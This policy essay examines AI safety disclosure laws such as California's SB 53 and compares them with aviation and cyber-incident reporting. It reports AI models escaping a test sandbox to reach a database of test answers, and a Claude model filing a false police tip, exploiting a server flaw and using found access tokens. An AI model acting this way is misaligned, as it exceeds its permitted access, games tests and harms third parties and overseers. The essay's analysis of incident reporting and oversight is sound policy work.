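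The law may also have shaped what the frameworks contain. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, one of the four main risks in the EU's Code, and Anthropic added risk levels for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026. Neither change proves that the companies treat manipulation differently in practice.

Microsoft halved the minimum frequency at which it promised to review its framework, and its changelog said that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires a review at least every twelve months. A legal minimum can raise the standards of companies below it, but it also gives companies above it a respectable reason to lower theirs.

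There seems to be no documented case of a developer delaying or changing a release because of what it had to disclose. Developers have sometimes published documentation only after the release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google took so long to publish the documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether the company was keeping its public commitments. Those commitments were voluntary, whereas SB 53 now requires transparency reports.

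Companies may be copying each other's promises, including weaker ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without them. That September Google DeepMind said its release decisions could take into account how much risk a model added to that already posed by competitors' models. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise to pause training in certain circumstances with a promise to delay if it had a significant lead. Meta also retreated from its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

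This resembles what happened when boards could see what rival companies paid their chief executives. Publication lets each developer see how little its competitors have promised, and a company that promises more may fear losing business to them. But the developers would have faced the same competitive pressure without published frameworks and could have reached similar conclusions independently, so the sequence of dates is only suggestive.

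### The first accusations under SB 53

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework, which SB 53 had made binding. At that risk level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

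OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, didn't think the framework's wording was ambiguous at all.

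Because of SB 53, a small campaign group could compare two public documents and accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, which it couldn't have done when OpenAI's framework was only a voluntary promise. But OpenAI itself had written the unclear sentence at issue, clarified it in a different document, and produced the relevant test result. If a developer can settle doubts about its framework in its own favour on the day of a release, rather than openly changing the commitment as SB 53 allows, the framework binds it less than the law suggests.

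The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding on the complaint seems to have followed.

Another possible breach has attracted much less attention. In June 2026 xAI published a new version of its framework with 44 changes that Zhu classifies as material, 24 of which weakened it. One change removed a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a standard test and substituted general language about acceptable risk. Zhu found no explanation from xAI. If the revision was also material under SB 53, xAI should have published a justification within 30 days. But the law doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking it.

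California has acted more forcefully over cybersecurity incidents. At the end of September 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that included an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws. In November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

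No court has ruled on these allegations. A claim that a company misled the public could rest on SB 53 or on California's older consumer laws, so the suit by itself isn't evidence that the new disclosure duties are working. The investigation also seems to have started with an incident, rather than with an official finding a problem in a framework or transparency report.

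## What to publish and what to tell only the government

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its model can tell everyone, tell only a government, or tell the government first and everyone else later. Publication lets journalists, researchers and rivals check the developer's account and press for a fix. It can also show criminals how to exploit the fault, give away trade secrets and make the developer less willing to look for more faults. Confidential reporting avoids most of these problems, but it works only if officials understand the report and act on it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they have.

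*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different recipients. Governments would see the most, including plans for training runs that haven't started. Other developers and independent experts would see evidence about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not how a company builds its models. A developer would get its rivals' safety information only if it shared its own. Reports to rivals and experts could omit the name of the developer that supplied the information.

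This scheme gives the public almost nothing new. That suits developers such as Google DeepMind, where three of the ten writers did the work. But other industries have long kept some safety reports confidential, and aviation has done so with apparent success.

### Pilots and hacked companies

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

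The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, therefore took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics now send NASA accounts of their mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it usually waives the penalty for a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days.

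NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. The protection seems to be a large part of why people report. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that detected planes flying too close together. The researcher Michal Tamuz found in 1987 that pilots then reported more of their own errors, presumably to secure protection before the FAA caught them. The number of reports depends partly on people's reasons for reporting, so NASA warns against treating it as a measure of danger.

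A government can receive plenty of reports and still fail to prevent a disaster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in the previous three years or so when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport. The government already had these records but didn't act on them in time.

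American rules on hacking rely more on public disclosure. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They may omit technical details that would hamper their response, and the attorney general can allow a delay if publication would threaten national security or public safety. Disclosing an incident does not give a company immunity from lawsuits.

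The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 disclosures by 48 companies in roughly the first year, and fewer than one in ten described a material impact. This count can't be compared directly with NASA's, because NASA's scheme covers small slips by individuals rather than serious incidents at companies. Companies often filed before they knew how serious the incident was. A short deadline makes such vague filings more likely, and investors learn little from them. Criminals can also exploit the deadline. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, a ransomware gang complained to the securities regulator that one of its victims had failed to disclose the attack, apparently to increase the pressure to pay.

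Telling the people affected has a better record. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to notify people whose data had been stolen cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent. People who receive a notice can cancel their cards, which investors reading a stock market filing can't do for them.

In aviation, federal investigators publish their findings on crashes, so confidentiality mostly protects people who report near misses. The same division would make sense for AI, but two differences limit the comparison. There are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a developer's name from a report may not hide its identity, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A company may also be protecting a product worth billions of dollars, whereas a pilot who reports an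 error is protecting a personal licence.

### Frameworks and test results

Safety frameworks have the strongest case for full publication, because little in them would help an attacker and outsiders can notice when they change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people planning an attack, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A regulator might have accepted the new wording without telling anyone. The main exception is detail about how a company guards its models against theft, which should go only to the government.

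Developers can safely publish what a dangerous-capability test was meant to detect, how many attempts the model had, how often it succeeded and what they concluded. They should give the test questions only to the government, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain part of a recipe. Publishing the questions would also let them leak into training data and spoil the test.

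The developer usually decides what to publish and what to tell only the government. Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it expects the text to make misuse easier, or if the text would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Staff and some outside reviewers see the full version and comment on whether the cuts are appropriate. This check is useful, but it depends on reviewers being free to disagree in public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld an incident from one report even though Claude, reviewing the full text, rated the incident important and said the company could publish it in some form. A trust with the power to order an outside audit of the reports hadn't done so.

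SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the state unredacted copies of the documents they publish. If it did, an official could compare the two versions and challenge redactions that protected only a developer's reputation.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers use some of the most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. These models can still hurt people outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane falling on people during a test flight.

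SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify which facts about the models to include. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) listed such facts in four categories and considered the case for and against disclosing each.

| What the developer would disclose | Why it helps | What could go wrong |
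|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, such as test scores and the share of computing given to internal models | Shows how quickly AI is speeding up AI research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may race to match it |
| Usage, such as how long models work unsupervised and how many of their changes a person reviews | Shows how far an error could spread | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
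| Safeguards, such as monitoring and attempts to defeat it | Lets experts find weaknesses | Shows an attacker, or a model with harmful aims, what to avoid |
| Governance, such as banned uses and who has access | Shows whether anyone would catch an insider's misuse | Discourages self-criticism, or lets a company point to laxer rivals |

Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators, at least every 90 days and whenever internal use changes significantly. Their four priorities include the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That figure seems particularly good to publish because it is easy to compare between companies, gives attackers little help and would show whether people were losing control of the work. It would still need a definition of "review", since an engineer could approve changes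 without reading them.

They also think developers have little incentive to mislead in these reports, because a false claim would leave a written record. But auditors in Gujarat also left a written record, and they weren't honest until someone else began repeating their measurements.

Outsiders can do something similar for AI without publishing everything they find. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer with more to hide can refuse.

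### Security weaknesses

A weakness in a safeguard is better published after a delay than kept secret permanently. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The delay gives the company time to fix the flaw, and the deadline keeps it from postponing the fix indefinitely. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public.

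A trick that gets past a model's refusals may be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, and it may work on several companies' models. The developer should therefore tell its rivals as well as the government. Publication can wait until a fix exists, but if there is none by the deadline, the developer could at least disclose that the weakness exists and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it. When a model finds a weakness in somebody else's system, that system's owner needs to know before anyone else.

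### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that the sender had seen someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

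Anthropic published the case on 9 October along with others. One model had used a flaw in a university's server to run its own commands. Another had found access tokens in a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

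The police were angrier about the delay. As The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. The whole delay was in fact closer to three months:

72 days to discover + 9 days to report = 81 days

No reporting deadline would have shortened this delay much, because deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. Under a 72-hour limit, the police would have heard on 1 October, after 75 days instead of 81.

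The new laws probably wouldn't have required a report at all.

| Rule | Would it have covered the tip? | Who would have received the report | Deadline after discovery on 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not: nobody died or was hurt, and the model didn't deceive Anthropic to escape its controls | Office of Emergency Services | 13 October |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and the definition is nearly the same | Department of Financial Services | 1 October |
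| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet in force, and the definition is similar | State emergency officials | 1 October |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, as there was no serious harm | The Commission's AI Office | 13 October at the latest |
| White House statement of 9 October | Yes, had it existed | The government, the organisations affected and the public | "Immediately" |

It's also doubtful that Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, used enough computing to count as a frontier model under the state laws. Even if the tip had met every definition, none of the three state laws would have required Anthropic to tell the police department. State laws on stolen data require notice to the people affected, but the police found no sign that any data had been compromised.

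Victims who are notified can also act as independent witnesses, even when the developer controls the published account. Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations' names out of its report at their request, to protect their systems. The Philadelphia police were still free to speak, and their statement gave the dates on which Anthropic had found and reported the tip.

The White House announced its reporting rule the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and fix them. Curi and colleagues note that the statement named no penalty. The task force didn't formally adopt its charter until the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The statement cited a memorandum that developers had signed, but President Trump had called the companies' September agreement to police themselves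 "morally binding", which doesn't mean enforceable.

The instruction is also too broad if read literally. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), developers and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an evaluator might consider a problem. Most weren't known to have caused harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. The White House statement set no threshold, and the state laws' threshold is so high that it excludes nearly all of these cases.

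NASA's scheme suggests that an agency can handle this many reports if it has people to sort them. Developers could send minor cases to the government in regular batches, and the agency could publish the patterns. If an action reached an outside organisation's systems, the developer could have to tell that organisation and the government by a short deadline, then publish an account once the fault was fixed or after a set period. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a step in this direction, a new OpenAI reporting framework meant to get incidents published before the company has fully worked out the cause.

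The 72-day delay needs a different remedy. A rule could require developers that let a model act on real websites to monitor it as it acts, or to review the logs within a few days. Anthropic cut off live internet access in its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI discovered one of its incidents after 22 days and another after 10, so faster detection seems possible, though these were different kinds of fault.

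### Whether publication would discourage testing

Anthropic found the false tip because it searched its logs. A company that never searched would have had no tip to disclose and would not have angered a police department. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from rigorous testing, and Charnock and colleagues report a similar concern from METR about internal reviews. The paradox that Matthews and Postlewaite described also applies to an AI company's own records.

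Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search a year of old test logs. The search costs $1 million, the developer expects to find ten incidents, and fixing the underlying faults would be worth $15 million to it. If it must publish each incident under its own name, at a cost of $2 million each in lost business and legal trouble, the search is worth:

15 − 1 − (10 × 2) = −$6 million

The developer won't search. If it can report confidentially at a cost of $0.5 million per incident, the sum becomes:

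15 − 1 − (10 × 0.5) = $9 million

Searching for incidents pays off for a company when reporting an incident costs it less than $1.4 million. The real figures are unknown and will vary between companies. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals may value the repairs more, but bad publicity may also hurt it more.

No study appears to have measured whether disclosure duties have reduced AI testing, and recent events don't settle the question. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and found incidents going back to April. It published them and kept searching. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger review, published in September, and the October cases came after that. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI and Google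 DeepMind are also strengthening their tests.

But these companies were mostly publishing by choice, and the theory predicts more testing when firms can keep bad results private. More capable models also need more tests whatever the law requires. A strict duty to publish everything could therefore still plausibly discourage testing, but that is a poor argument against SB 53, which lets developers summarise their results and keep most incidents private.

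Mandatory tests would force developers to look for dangers, but only those that officials can specify in advance, such as help with biological weapons. Kumari describes an Anthropic paper from November arguing that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A developer could have passed a legally required single-prompt test while its model gave dangerous answers ten messages later, and it would have had no legal reason to look further.

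Confidential first reports encourage that kind of voluntary search only if developers avoid it for fear of publicity. A company that expects the regulator to fine it or block its model still has a reason not to look, even if its report stays private. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers that report. Aviation's limits on such protection would also work well here. The protection could cover only prompt reports of unintended failures, and exclude serious harm and deliberate violations. One agency could also collect the reports while another imposes penalties, as NASA and the FAA do. California divides these jobs between different offices, but SB 53 lets the office that collects reports pass them to the one that imposes penalties, and gives the developer no immunity.

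The engineers who run the tests resemble pilots more than their employers do. Anthropic's summer incidents happened because somebody had misconfigured a test environment, leaving models connected to the internet when the models had been told they weren't. The first person to notice such a mistake may well be the person who made it. Whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report their employer's wrongdoing, and none of the frontier AI laws gives engineers a safe way to report their own mistakes, as NASA's scheme does for pilots.
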